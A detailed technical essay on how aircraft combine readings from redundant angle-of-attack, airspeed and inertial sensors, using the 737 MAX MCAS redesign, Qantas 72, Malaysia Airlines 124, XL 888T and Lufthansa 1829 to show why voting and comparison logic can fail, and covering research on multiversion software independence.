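Both crews would still have had a shaking control column and conflicting airspeeds, because the redesign did not apply the comparison to those systems. The stall warning uses the same two vanes but does not require them to agree, so either one can set it off. Satcom Guru explains that this leaves the other side's warning intact if one sensor dies, but also lets one faulty sensor cause a false warning. The rule is sensible for a warning, because the pilot still decides what to do, but a false warning also distracts the pilot from everything else.

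Several pilots' unions wanted a procedure for silencing a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. The FAA tried this in 42 simulator runs. Its pilots could not reach the breaker with their belts and harnesses properly fastened, and one had to leave his seat. In one case, pulling the wrong breaker silenced the shaker but introduced new faults that were hard to recognise. The FAA decided that pulling the breaker was riskier than leaving the shaker on. EASA considered the same evidence of overloaded crews but allowed the procedure.

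### Continuing on one sensor after a flagged fault

If the electronics instead detect a fault in one vane's circuit and mark its reading invalid, the computer can identify which sensor to ignore. It skips the comparison and the median step, and MCAS continues on the remaining vane for the rest of the flight. The system is therefore fail-operational for a flagged fault, but fail-passive for an erroneous signal that the electronics don't flag.

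This leaves MCAS relying on a single vane again, the arrangement behind the accidents. The British Airline Pilots Association and Turkey's aviation authority were among those who objected to parts of the failure logic, including keeping MCAS available after certain sensor failures. The FAA replied that an undetected failure of the second vane on the same flight would be "extremely improbable", which in aviation means roughly one in a billion flight hours. It added that if this did happen, MCAS would activate once and the pilots could still control the aircraft.

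The estimates support this if the failures are independent. KNKT's pessimistic estimate for undetected errors was one per million sensor hours. With two hours of flight remaining, the surviving vane would have about a two in a million chance of an undetected error. A flagged fault followed by an undetected error in the other vane would then occur less than once in a billion flight hours, as long as flagged faults occur less than once in 2,000 flight hours. An individual aircraft can have flagged faults far more often than that for a time. The Lion Air aircraft had them on several flights in three days, although even then an undetected fault in the other vane on the same flight would have been very unlikely. A shared cause, such as hail that damages both vanes, would make the estimate too low.

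Still, it is odd to argue that the aircraft is safe without MCAS and then keep MCAS running on an unchecked sensor. Speed Trim is a better reason for continuing, since it works in ordinary manual flight and is therefore useful more often. But the software could, in principle, have kept Speed Trim and dropped only MCAS. The risk is small with or without MCAS, and keeping it for the remaining hour or two has little benefit.

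### Switching off without AOA DISAGREE

The pilots' displays have their own comparison. AOA DISAGREE, the message missing from most MAX aircraft before the accidents, is now standard, but it appears only when the vanes differ by more than 10° for more than 10 seconds. MCAS switches off at a smaller difference. With the flaps up and a difference that persists, the outcomes are:

| Difference between vanes | MCAS and Speed Trim | SPEED TRIM FAIL light | AOA DISAGREE message |
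|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5.5° | Available | Off | Absent |
| More than 5.5°, up to 10° | Off for the flight | On | Absent |
| More than 10° | Off for the flight | On | Appears after 10 seconds |

If the vanes settle 7° apart, the crew gets a general caution and a light showing that Speed Trim has failed, but no message that the angle-of-attack sensors disagree. A larger disagreement can have the same result if it lasts longer than the MCAS timer but less than 10 seconds.

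The missing message matters because each alert leads to a different checklist. SPEED TRIM FAIL requires no action from the crew. AOA DISAGREE leads to the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which could be useful because a wrong angle of attack also distorts the airspeed and altitude displays. Separate messages appear if the airspeed or altitude readings differ enough, so a crew with vanes 7° apart may still be directed to that checklist. The missing message matters less on the ground, because the computer stores a maintenance record whenever it disables MCAS.

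The wider limit is defensible because AOA DISAGREE also has to work near the ground with the flaps out, whereas Boeing derived the 5.5° figure for flight with the flaps up. If the alert appeared too readily, crews would also run the airspeed checklist unnecessarily.

### The dispute over a third sensor

Some commenters suggested letting the pilots resolve a disagreement between sensors by giving each flight control computer its own vane and letting the crew switch between them. The FAA rejected this because it would remove the comparison, let one faulty vane trigger MCAS again and leave the pilots to deal with the fault under time pressure.

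Many others wanted a third sensor, or a third value calculated from other measurements, so that MCAS could keep running after one vane failed. The FAA answered that the extra redundancy was unnecessary because the aircraft could land safely without MCAS.

For MCAS alone, the FAA's answer is hard to fault. According to Boeing's *737 Updates*, most crews will probably never meet a situation that activates it. Suppose such a situation arises on one flight in 10,000. At KNKT's error rate, the chance that one of the two vanes gives a false reading during a two-hour flight is about four in a million, so if the two events were independent, they would coincide on about one flight in 2.5 billion. They are not fully independent, because a bad vane distracts the crew and distorts their airspeed readings, which makes it easier to fly too slowly. But even if that made a high angle of attack a thousand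 times more likely, the two would coincide on about one flight in 2.5 million, and the crew would then have a lighter control column but could still control the aircraft.

The critics had a stronger case about the rest of the aircraft. Curtis Ewbank, a former Boeing engineer who had reported flaws in the MAX, pointed out in AirInsight that the air data units, stall warning and displays still responded to bad angle-of-attack data. He recommended adding a third sensor and calculated values like those on the Boeing 787. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, thought the MCAS fix was fine, according to AVweb's *Sully Says MAX Needs More Fixes*. But he also wanted a third source of angle-of-attack data, not necessarily another vane. Switching off is a much worse response for airspeed than for MCAS, because pilots need a reliable airspeed throughout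 the flight.

EASA shared this concern. With each generation of the 737, more systems depended on the angle of attack, and the EASA report says the design relied heavily on pilots to manage a single sensor failure. In September 2020, EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said that Boeing would add a synthetic third sensor, software that calculates the angle independently of the vanes. Aviation Week's *EASA Sees 737 MAX Approval In November* reported that this requirement went beyond the FAA's. Ky also said that the number of probes mattered less than the probability of a wrong reading starting a catastrophic chain of events. The following month, BNN Bloomberg (2020) reported that he considered the aircraft safe to return that year, even though the synthetic sensor would take 20 to 24 months to develop.

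By January 2021 the plan, or at least the description of it, had changed. EASA told FlightGlobal that it had asked Boeing to consider a third angle-of-attack sensor and that Boeing had studied the idea and decided against it. The reason was that the 737 has separate computers on the left and right, each reading its own vane, and no central unit that collects the signals, so a third sensor would have required "a significant engineering effort".

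That objection had a technical basis. According to Satcom Guru, if engineers simply added a centre vane and had the left and right systems each compare themselves with it, a failure of the centre vane could disable both systems. To avoid this, a new stage would have to read all three vanes, choose a value and pass it to every system that needs one. Lemme also argued that a third sensor would add little availability if each sensor had good checks for its own faults, and might even reduce availability without such checks.

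EASA accepted Boeing's alternative, which combined better monitoring of the two existing sensors with a switch for choosing the source of air data. It acknowledged that there was "no formal requirement" for a third sensor and that the aircraft might still lose some of its speed-trim function after a failure. EASA had already concluded that the MAX could fly and land safely without MCAS, so it had little reason to insist on a third sensor to keep MCAS running.

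## Voting among three sensors, and how one fault still got through on Qantas 72

Switching off after a disagreement suits MCAS because the 737 MAX can fly without it. The Airbus A330 relies much more heavily on angle-of-attack measurements. Its pilots' commands pass through computers that use the angle throughout the flight and automatically push the nose down if it gets too high. Airbus fitted three angle-of-attack vanes so that two can outvote a faulty third and the computers can keep working.

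The usual method is to take the median of three current readings, rather than of two current readings and a stored value. If two working vanes read 2° and 3° and a broken one reads 50°, the average is about 18° but the median is 3°. If the broken vane reads −40° instead, the median is 2°. However wrong one reading is, the median stays within the range of the two correct ones, so the software can use it without first identifying the failed vane.

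Median selection also adds little risk of missing a needed intervention. A vane stuck at a low angle makes the median equal to the lower of the two healthy readings. If that reading is 1° below the true angle, and the angle is rising at 2° per second, the protection activates half a second late. The two-vane comparison on the MAX can delay activation by up to 2.75 seconds at the same rate.

The system still needs to remove a faulty sensor eventually, because a second failure could make the median wrong. The A330's computers compare each reading with the median, and if one stays too far away for too long, they ignore its source for the rest of the flight. That leaves two sources, which have the same weakness as the two vanes on the MAX.

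On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when faulty data from one unit got past these defences. The other two units were working normally. The aircraft pitched down twice without any command from the pilots, injuring at least 119 of the 315 people on board.

### Why Airbus averaged two vanes

*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report on the accident, explains how the computers processed angle of attack. Each vane feeds its own air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU), which also supplies airspeed, altitude and attitude. Three primary flight control computers read all three ADIRUs 25 times a second. For most measurements, they use the median of the three values.

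Angle of attack was an exception because of where the vanes are. Vane 1 is on the left of the nose, and vanes 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand vanes can be wrong in the same way and outvote the left one, even if it is the most accurate. Something like this happened in December 1991 on a test flight of the A340, which shares the A330's flight control design. Both right-hand vanes were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the correct data from the left vane.

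Airbus redesigned the algorithm to use the average of vanes 1 and 2, one from each side. An average gives no protection against a wild value, so the new design surrounded it with checks:

1. In normal operation, the computers limit how fast the averaged value can change.
2. If vane 1 or vane 2 differs from the median of all three by more than a set threshold, the computers stop using the current readings and hold the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
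3. If any vane stays beyond the threshold for more than one second, the computers reject that ADIRU's air data for the rest of the flight. After the hold, they average the two remaining vanes.
4. If they have not rejected a vane, they average the current readings of vanes 1 and 2 when the hold ends. For this one sample they apply no rate limit and no comparison with the median. Normal operation then resumes.

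The algorithm had to take a fresh, unchecked sample before it could start a second hold. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest time the aircraft could safely fly on a stored angle during a rapid manoeuvre. If one hold could lead straight into another, the computers might keep using old data while the real angle climbed towards a stall.

It also appears safe except when a fault goes away and comes back. A fault that lasts more than a second leads to rejection before the hold ends, and a shorter one is over by then.

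| Fault on vane 1's signal | Response | Error in the angle used |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps and stays wrong | Hold, reject after 1 second, then use vanes 2 and 3 | None |
| Drifts steadily away | The same, once it passes the threshold | Small, before the threshold |
| One spike shorter than 1 second | Hold, then return to normal | None |
| A second spike that is over before the hold ends | The same hold continues | None |
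| A second spike present when the hold ends | Accept the spike as valid | Large |

### Two spikes, 1.2 seconds apart

At 12:40 local time, ADIRU 1 began sending brief wrong values, or spikes, for many of its measurements. Between spikes its air data were correct. It failed to detect most of the spikes and labelled them valid. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew began to receive contradictory stall and overspeed warnings. The captain's speed and altitude displays fluctuated, so he flew by the standby instruments and the first officer's display.

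Two minutes later, two spikes in the angle of attack occurred 1.2 seconds apart. The flight recorder sampled the angle only once a second, too slowly to capture the whole pattern, so Airbus reconstructed it by finding simulator inputs that reproduced the recorded elevator movements.

| Time from the start of the first spike | Vane 1's signal | Vane 2's signal | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
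| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| After the first spike, before 1.2 seconds | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° (unchecked) |
| Until about 1.6 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| After about 1.6 seconds | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° |

The 26° is (50.6 + 2.3)/2, rounded down. With vane 3 also working normally, a plain median would have stayed close to 2.3° throughout.

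An angle-of-attack value of 26° triggered two automatic interventions at once. High angle-of-attack protection, which prevents stalls, added 4° of nose-down elevator. Anti pitch-up compensation, which counters the nose's tendency to rise at high speed and high angle of attack, added 6°. The captain pulled back on his sidestick almost immediately, but for about 1.8 seconds his input had no effect. The aircraft pitched to 8.4° nose down and threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. It lost 690 feet before the captain returned it to its original altitude.

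The rate limit did not apply to the jump from 2.3° to 26°, because that happened on the unchecked sample, but it slowed the return. A second spike that lasted about 0.4 seconds beyond the hold therefore produced a nose-down command lasting 1.8 seconds.

A larger spike, above 57.7°, would have done less harm. With vane 2 at 2.3°, it would have raised the averaged angle above 30°, and the computers would have switched to a simpler control mode without high angle-of-attack protection. That would have left only the 6° of anti pitch-up compensation.

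The aircraft's three flight control computers all used the same algorithm, so having three gave no protection against this flaw. Each computer has two channels that check each other's calculations. The channels read the vanes at slightly different moments, so they disagreed during the pitch-down, and control passed from the first computer to the third and then to the second. Less than three minutes after the first pitch-down, with the second computer in control, a more complicated series of at least four spikes caused another pitch-down. This time the pilots' inputs had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. The faults recorded during the two events then put the aircraft into the simpler control mode, which limited the effect of further spikes.

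The crew could have prevented the first pitch-down only by switching off the air data part of ADIRU 1. Their displays showed no instruction to do that, and the ATSB considered it unreasonable to expect them to work it out in two minutes. After the accident, Airbus issued a procedure for the fault. When another Qantas A330 had the same kind of ADIRU failure in December 2008, its crew switched the air data off after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down.

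### How rare was the failure?

The value 50.6° was probably part of the aircraft's 37,000-foot altitude, which ADIRU 1 appears to have sent with the label for angle of attack. An ADIRU sends each measurement as a string of binary digits with a label identifying it. For angle of attack, the largest digit is worth 45° and the fourth largest is worth 5.625°, which add up to 50.625°. For altitude, the same two digits are worth 32,768 and 4,096 feet, which add up to 36,864 feet. The remaining 136 feet fall in digits too small for the recorder to store as part of an angle.

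Investigators never found the cause. They thought it was unlikely to be a software bug, interference or an ordinary hardware fault, and they had too little evidence to say whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had hit a chip.

The same ADIRU had produced spurious stall warnings for 30 minutes on a flight in 2006, with no reported effect on the flight path. Even on Qantas 72, the algorithm filtered out almost all the spikes. But the chance that at least one gets through rises quickly with the number of spikes. During the first twelve minutes, a few percent of the recorder's samples contained a spike. If the spikes were randomly timed, each hold had a few percent chance of ending during one. Twice as many spikes would produce about twice as many holds, each twice as likely to end during a spike, so the expected number of failures would quadruple. A problem was therefore very unlikely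 on a flight with a couple of spikes but a considerable risk on one with dozens.

Qantas 72 was the only known case of this flaw causing a pitch-down in over 28 million A330 and A340 flight hours. The ATSB classified the event as "hazardous" and found the rate acceptable, since the limit for such failures was one in ten million hours. That conclusion is a little generous, because with just one event, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in a billion hours to one in five million. Only about 44% of the fleet had this model of ADIRU at the end of 2008. If that share was typical of the whole period, the event occurred in about 12 million relevant hours, only just within the limit. Airbus's own target was less than one in a billion, which is hard to reconcile with either figure.

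The ATSB's argument that the flaw was very unlikely to destroy an aircraft is stronger. Anti pitch-up compensation works only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear up. Below 500 feet, high angle-of-attack protection acts only after a high reading has lasted two seconds, and the computers would have rejected the ADIRU if any single spike had lasted that long. This delay also applies in a real emergency, so an aircraft approaching a stall near the ground gets help two seconds later. Just above 500 feet, where the delay does not apply, Airbus's simulations showed a height loss of less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing.

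### The redesigned algorithm

Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold. The new algorithm still averages vanes 1 and 2, because the sideslip problem remains, but it adds checks that all three readings are consistent. It also monitors each reading for oscillation. If it finds any, it rejects that reading's ADIRU for the rest of the flight, so a source that repeatedly goes wrong and recovers can no longer keep returning to the calculation.

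The drawback is that the computers may permanently reject a source that is right most of the time, as ADIRU 1 was, and then have only two vanes left. This seems better than a false intervention that the pilots can't override, especially since the spikes on Qantas 72 continued until landing.

Qantas's A330s had an interim version of the new software by November 2009. Airbus also reviewed how the computers handled other measurements and found weaknesses in several. None was significant, and all could occur only when one ADIRU was already unavailable. The A320 and A380 had never used the hold.

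### A known bad sensor returns on Malaysia Airlines 124

Three years before Qantas 72, another aircraft leaving Perth pitched up because of a different flaw in the logic that selects sensors. On 1 August 2005, Malaysia Airlines flight 124, a Boeing 777, was climbing through 38,000 feet when its displays showed it close to both its maximum speed and its stall speed. The nose rose, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The captain disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth.

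The 777's main ADIRU houses its redundant components in one box, including six accelerometers, which measure changes in the aircraft's motion. ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traces the fault back more than four years, to June 2001, when accelerometer 5 failed. Most accelerometers fail by giving a zero output, but this one gave high values. The software correctly excluded it.

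When the airline later switched the aircraft's power off and on, the ADIRU restarted. A maintenance computer had stored a record of the failure, but the ADIRU's software did not check that record as it started up. When accelerometer 6 failed in August 2005, the software excluded it and, in the same step, brought accelerometer 5 back into the flight control calculations. The upset began about a second later.

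Every version of the software contained this error. In version 3, other functions happened to suppress its effect. Version 4, released in 1998, changed those functions to make workshop repairs easier, which exposed the error again. From then on, the software could also reinstate a component after a temporary fault. This helps keep equipment available, but it requires a reliable record of permanent faults.

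The maintenance computer logged an internal fault after the ADIRU's first failure, but the airline had no obligation to replace the unit. Boeing treated replacement at that stage as an economic decision because enough working parts remained. Johnson and Holloway argue in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* that fault-tolerant software can hide early failures from crews and mechanics until the system can no longer cope with another. Boeing's pilot manuals included a checklist for unreliable airspeed on its other aircraft but not on the 777, because the 777's redundancy was supposed to prevent the problem. Boeing added one in December 2006.

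An airline need not ground an aircraft after every internal fault, since much of the reason for fitting six parts is to let the aircraft fly safely with one failed. But if a failed sensor stays in the unit for four years, a software error could bring it back into use at any point in that time. Replacing the unit after the first failure would have prevented this upset, even with the faulty software.

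### Why the tests missed both flaws

Airbus's safety assessment had identified the hazard that occurred on Qantas 72, an erroneously high angle of attack causing a nose-down command that the crew can't counteract, and rated it "hazardous". The only cause the engineers found was two air data sources giving wrong angles at the same time, which they calculated would happen less than once in a billion hours. They had also considered failures of a single ADIRU, including spikes, and concluded that the algorithm could handle them.

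The available information supported that mistaken conclusion. The ADIRU manufacturer's own analysis of possible failures did not include repeated spikes. Airbus knew that angle-of-attack spikes occurred on many flights, but it had seen only a few on any one flight. It tested the redesigned algorithm against the problem from the 1991 test flight and checked that the change had not broken anything else. According to the ATSB, realistic testing would have included two spikes 1.2 seconds apart only if somebody had already suspected a problem. Regulators were also unlikely to catch the flaw, because they would not normally look closely at a change of this kind.

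The software did what its specification required, but the specification was wrong, and tests against a specification can't reveal that kind of error. The flaw was missed even though the final assessment of the flight control system ran to more than 2,000 pages.

The ATSB thought that engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically testing the algorithm with all types of input in each of its modes, especially during the transitions between them. It acknowledged that such testing would be difficult for a whole flight control system, but thought it more justifiable for a small, safety-critical change.

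This algorithm would not have needed many tests. The computers took 25 samples a second, so a two-second window contains 50 samples. Testing one-sample spikes at every possible pair of moments in that window takes 50 × 49/2 = 1,225 tests. Any pair 30 samples apart would have exposed the flaw. A test passes if, while two healthy vanes hold steady, one faulty vane does not move the output far from their readings. Engineers can run these tests without knowing what might cause a spike, which investigators still don't know.

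Such a test is easier to design after the accident. Someone in 1991 would have had to choose to test pairs of spikes, rather than single spikes or drifts, and to use a two-second window, because a one-second window would have missed the problem. Still, a designer who adds a 1.2-second hold has a good reason to test what happens just after it ends.

The Malaysian flaw also depended on a sequence in which one accelerometer failed with a high output, the unit restarted, and a second accelerometer failed while the first was still giving high values. No certification test included all of these steps, and Johnson and Holloway thought tests chosen by risk were unlikely to have included them. Testing a basic set of combinations is again manageable. Six accelerometers form 30 ordered pairs, and if each accelerometer can fail high or fail to zero, with or without a restart between the failures, that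 makes 240 tests. The number grows quickly when engineers add gyroscopes, processors and power supplies, so they can't test every combination. The manufacturer did test the corrected software by failing several internal parts and then restarting the unit.

Both errors involved stored information. The Airbus software stored an angle and tracked how long to use it, and the Boeing software stored which sensors had failed. A plain median of three sensors uses only their current readings, so the order of past faults can't affect it. Airbus had a good reason not to use a plain median, but each stored value or timer it added created another transition to test.

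The 777 also had a simple safeguard outside the faulty software. Its primary flight computer used median selection on some values and compared the ADIRU's accelerations with those from a backup unit that had its own accelerometers. During development, Boeing concluded from its analysis that the ADIRU could not produce the kind of faulty output this safeguard protected against, so the safeguard was no longer necessary. Boeing kept it anyway, and it made the upset on Malaysia Airlines 124 less severe.

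## When the majority of sensors is wrong

On Qantas 72, a plain median would have ignored the one faulty air data unit. Voting fails when two of three sensors are wrong in the same way, because they form the majority and the correct sensor appears faulty.

The argument for trusting a majority has three premises:

1. Each sensor is right most of the time.
2. Sensors that fail give different wrong readings, so they don't support each other.
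3. One sensor's failure doesn't make another's more likely, so two are rarely wrong at once.

If all three premises hold, the sensor outvoted in a two-to-one split has almost certainly failed. Aircraft sensors easily satisfy the first premise, but whether they satisfy the other two depends on why they fail.

Let q be the chance that a given vane alone is wrong, and c the chance that a given pair is wrong together with matching readings. Three vanes form three pairs, so a two-to-one split has probability 3q from single faults and 3c from matching pairs. The majority is therefore right in a fraction q/(q + c) of splits. If failures are independent and q is one in a million, c is at most about q², and the majority is wrong in at most about one split in a million. If c is instead a tenth of q, the majority is wrong in one split in eleven. Better sensors don't change this fraction if they reduce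 q and c in the same proportion.

### Two frozen vanes near Perpignan

On XL Airways Germany flight 888T, the crew was testing the systems of a leased Airbus A320 before its return to Air New Zealand, according to BEA's *Information Sheet I*. Three days earlier, workers at Perpignan had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the angle-of-attack sensors, although the cleaning procedure required it. Water got into sensors 1 and 2. The vanes have heaters, but Flight Safety Foundation notes that nothing heats the inside of the sensor body.

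On 27 November 2008, at about 32,000 feet, the water froze and both vanes stopped moving. James Albright's case study, which reproduces the BEA's findings, gives their positions as 4.2° and 3.8°. The readings were close because vanes that freeze together in steady flight both stop near the true angle, whereas a bent vane can give almost any reading. This kind of fault violates the second premise as well as the third.

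The aircraft's sensor monitoring gave no warning of the blockage. The one clue was a message to check the A320's weight, which the crew didn't notice. The message appeared because the weight estimated from the angle of attack differed from the takeoff weight minus the fuel burned.

The crew then tested the stall protection by slowing down until the system should have intervened. Airbus's manual specifies 14,000 feet for this test, but the crew started it at about 4,000 feet and levelled off at 3,000. Their displays showed the speeds at which the protection should act, but the aircraft calculated those limits from its current speed and the measured angle. With the angle frozen, each limit was a fixed fraction of the current speed. The limits therefore fell as the aircraft slowed, and it never reached them.

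At 99 knots, with the nose 18.6° up, the third sensor's correct reading set off the stall warning but did not activate the protection. The captain applied full thrust and pushed the stick forward, but the automatic trim had already moved the stabilizer fully nose-up. The control system then changed mode, which stopped the trim from moving the stabilizer back. The nose rose to 57° and the speed fell below 40 knots. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning, just before the aircraft hit the sea. All seven people on board died.

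The BEA cites both the improvised test and the frozen sensors in its explanation. Few crews would deliberately approach a stall at 3,000 feet, and Airbus instructs test crews in its manual to plan for the tested system not working. The frozen sensors were still enough to disable a protection the crew believed they had.

### The same fault pushes an A321's nose down

On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829 took off from Bilbao in rain with 109 people on board. According to the interim report by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015), vane 1 froze at 4.2° about eight minutes after takeoff, and vane 2 froze at 4.6° within another minute. The A321's protection used these two vanes, and the resulting angle was 4.5° according to Airbus's analysis.

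This time the frozen reading was too high. AlphaProt, the angle at which the protection starts to act, falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. The aircraft was accelerating as it climbed towards 31,000 feet, and by Mach 0.675 AlphaProt had fallen to 4.2°. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection became active and lowered the nose. The reading did not fall with the nose because the vanes could not move.

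When the protection is active, the sidestick sets a target angle of attack. The target is AlphaProt when the stick is released and a higher limit, AlphaMax, when it is fully back. At Mach 0.675, AlphaProt was 4.2° and AlphaMax was 5.8°. If the target rises evenly with stick travel, pulling the stick about a fifth of the way back would have matched the frozen 4.5° reading at first. But the dive increased the Mach number, which lowered both limits, and at Mach 0.79 the pilots needed two-thirds of full travel. If AlphaMax had fallen below 4.5°, even full back stick would not have stopped the nose from dropping.

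The nose dropped from 4.5° above the horizon to 3.5° below it, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds the captain took over and pulled fully back on the controls. The aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 feet, after losing roughly 4,000 feet.

During the dive, the computers rejected the third vane, the only one still working. They compared each reading with the mean of all three. If two vanes are stuck at the same value, the healthy vane is always twice as far from the mean as either stuck one, so it reaches the rejection limit first. For example, when the nose was 3.5° below the horizon and the flight path was roughly 5.5° below it, the true angle of attack was about 2°. The mean of that value and the two frozen readings of 4.5° is about 3.7°, which is 0.8° from the frozen vanes and 1.7° from the correct one.

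The captain had to keep pulling on the stick for more than 50 minutes while the crew exchanged messages with technicians on the ground. An onboard fault message referred to sensor 3, and the technicians suggested switching off its air data unit. The crew did so, but nothing changed, so they switched it back on. The technicians then looked at the three angles, which the aircraft had transmitted automatically, and realised that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen. When the crew switched off unit 2, the computers had only one accepted source left and changed to a mode without the protection. The crew could release the stick, the autopilot worked again, and they landed safely.

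The two frozen vanes caused a missed intervention on XL 888T and a false one on Lufthansa 1829. Changing the voting rule would have fixed only one of them:

| Rule for activating the protection | XL 888T, near the stall | Lufthansa 1829, during the dive |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | Acts, correctly | Acts, falsely |
| Two of three | Misses the danger | Acts, falsely |
| All three | Misses the danger | Does not act, correctly |

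### What regulators required

On 9 December 2014, EASA ordered airlines to add an emergency procedure to the flight manual. If the protection activates wrongly, the crew switches off two of the three air data units. This disables the protection and returns control to the pilots, which is sensible because they may not be able to tell in time which vane is right.

The manufacturer examined all three sensors with the BFU present and found no contamination or damage that explained the blockage. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3* (2018) required airlines to replace the captain's and first officer's sensors within 4 to 22 months, depending on the aircraft and sensor version. The type on the Lufthansa aircraft, made by UTC Aerospace Systems, appeared more vulnerable to bad weather than a newer Thales model designed for heavy rain.

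The FAA also required new software for the flight control computers. According to the US Department of Transportation's final rule, the software improves the detection of blocked vanes, including when several are blocked at once. EASA later let airlines remove the emergency procedure from aircraft with suitable software and Thales sensors in both pilots' positions.

### How improbable were two matching failures?

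Airbus's safety assessment for the A330 had put the probability of two wrong angle readings at the same time below its target of once in a billion flight hours, a level regulators call "extremely improbable". The ATSB reports that Airbus had already identified this scenario for the A320's original algorithm. The calculation used failure analyses from the makers of the air data units. The ATSB notes that such analyses generally deal with single failures, so they are a poor basis for estimating how likely one rinse is to put water into two sensors.

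The target can be met only if very few vane errors have shared causes. At KNKT's pessimistic rate of one undetected vane error per million hours, shared causes could account for at most 0.1% of errors (the beta factor). If vanes were ten times more reliable, the limit would be 1%, still far below the 15% SINTEF gives for process transmitters.

Another warning came between the two A320-family cases. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2014-0103* (2014) describes an A330 on which all the angle-of-attack probes became blocked during a climb, activating the protection. EASA's first emergency order about it took effect in December 2012, nearly two years before the Lufthansa flight. Suppose the A330 and A340 had flown 50 million hours by then, up from 28 million in 2009. At one failure per billion hours, the chance of seeing even one would have been only 5%. A single event is weak evidence, but together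 with the other two cases it makes the billion-hour estimate very hard to believe.

### When wrong airspeeds agree again

Airspeed comes from pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Drain holes let rainwater out. On 12 September 2015, a Virgin Australia Regional A320 left Perth with the holes blocked, and water corrupted all three airspeed systems at various times during takeoff and climb, as the ATSB found. (On Air France 447 in 2009, ice crystals blocked the probes.)

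The errors did not all occur at the same time, so the readings diverged and the aircraft's computers detected this. The autothrust and autopilot disconnected, and the computers generated an alert that the air data sources disagreed. But the alert area had only seven lines, and higher-priority engine alerts pushed this one off the screen. The crew didn't reach it for about eight and a half minutes, and by then all three airspeeds read 250 knots.

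Under the checklist, this agreement was evidence that airspeed had not caused the alert. If the speeds matched, the crew was to conclude that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, which created a "risk of undue stall warning". On the way down, the captain's airspeed again read lower than the other two. He switched to the standby source, but the crew kept to their earlier diagnosis. When a real stall warning sounded at about 2,550 feet, the captain repeatedly called "disregard". The warning stopped after six seconds, and the aircraft landed safely.

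The comparison worked on this flight, but the crew checked its result too late. The three matching readings showed only that the sensors agreed at that moment. A record of the earlier disagreement would have been more useful. Airbus responded by giving the air data alert a higher priority and removing the message about false stall warnings.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Designers can try to avoid shared software errors by having separate teams write programs for the same task and letting the programs vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple missile-defence problem. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers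 ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 130 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, nearly ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a theoretical explanation the year before. Some inputs are harder than others, and programmers who never speak to each other can still fail on the same hard ones. If θ is the chance that a newly written program fails on a given input, the chance that two separately written programs both fail on a random input is

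E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the value expected under independence, and the second is never negative. Suppose each program has a 10% chance of failing on any of the hardest 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million, but they actually both fail on one in 10,000.

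Researchers who favoured the multi-version approach, including Algirdas Avižienis's group at UCLA, criticised the experiment's methods and argued that a more disciplined development process would produce fewer shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never claimed that multiple versions were useless. In their data, majority voting reduced failures from about 700 per million inputs to 37, averaged over every possible group of three programs. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one per million. The 19-fold improvement may well justify the expense of multiple versions, but anyone who assumed independence in a safety case would have underestimated the failure rate more than thirtyfold.

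It is less clear how to make programs fail on different inputs. When Knight, Leveson and Susan Brilliant traced the faults, they found that some programmers had made equivalent mistakes, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same special cases. They doubted that using different programming languages would have helped much. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that if the inputs that are hard for one development method are easy for another, programs developed with the two methods could in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent. An error in a shared specification would still affect every version. The ATSB reports wide agreement that when software contributes to an accident, the flaw is usually in the requirements and not the code.

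### What each kind of diversity separates

Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, the common property that exposes several devices to the root cause. On XL 888T, the root cause was water in the sensors, and the coupling factors included a single rinse and a common sensor design. Diversity among the sensors removes some of the coupling factors but not the root cause.

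| What differs between sensors | What it separates | What often stays shared |
|---|---|---|
| Make | Design and production faults in one model | Mounting parts, weather, cleaning |
| Location | Local damage and disturbed airflow | Weather, sensor design, cleaning |
| Physical principle | Mechanisms such as ice on a bearing | Power, computers, some input data |
| Maintenance crew | One mechanic repeating a mistake | Instructions, test equipment, spare parts |

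Sensors of different makes may still share a cause of failure. EASA suspected that conical mounting plates had contributed to the A330 blockage, and Airbus had used those plates with both Thales and Goodrich probes. On A320-family aircraft, EASA's later rule required Thales sensors for the two pilots but still allowed one UTC Aerospace model in the standby position. If a shared defect froze both Thales sensors, they would still outvote the third. Three different makes would avoid this, but at least one would probably be worse in heavy rain than the best model available, so using the better sensor in both main positions seems right. Rausand and Lundteigen add that some industries avoid diversity because the extra complexity can cause maintenance errors.

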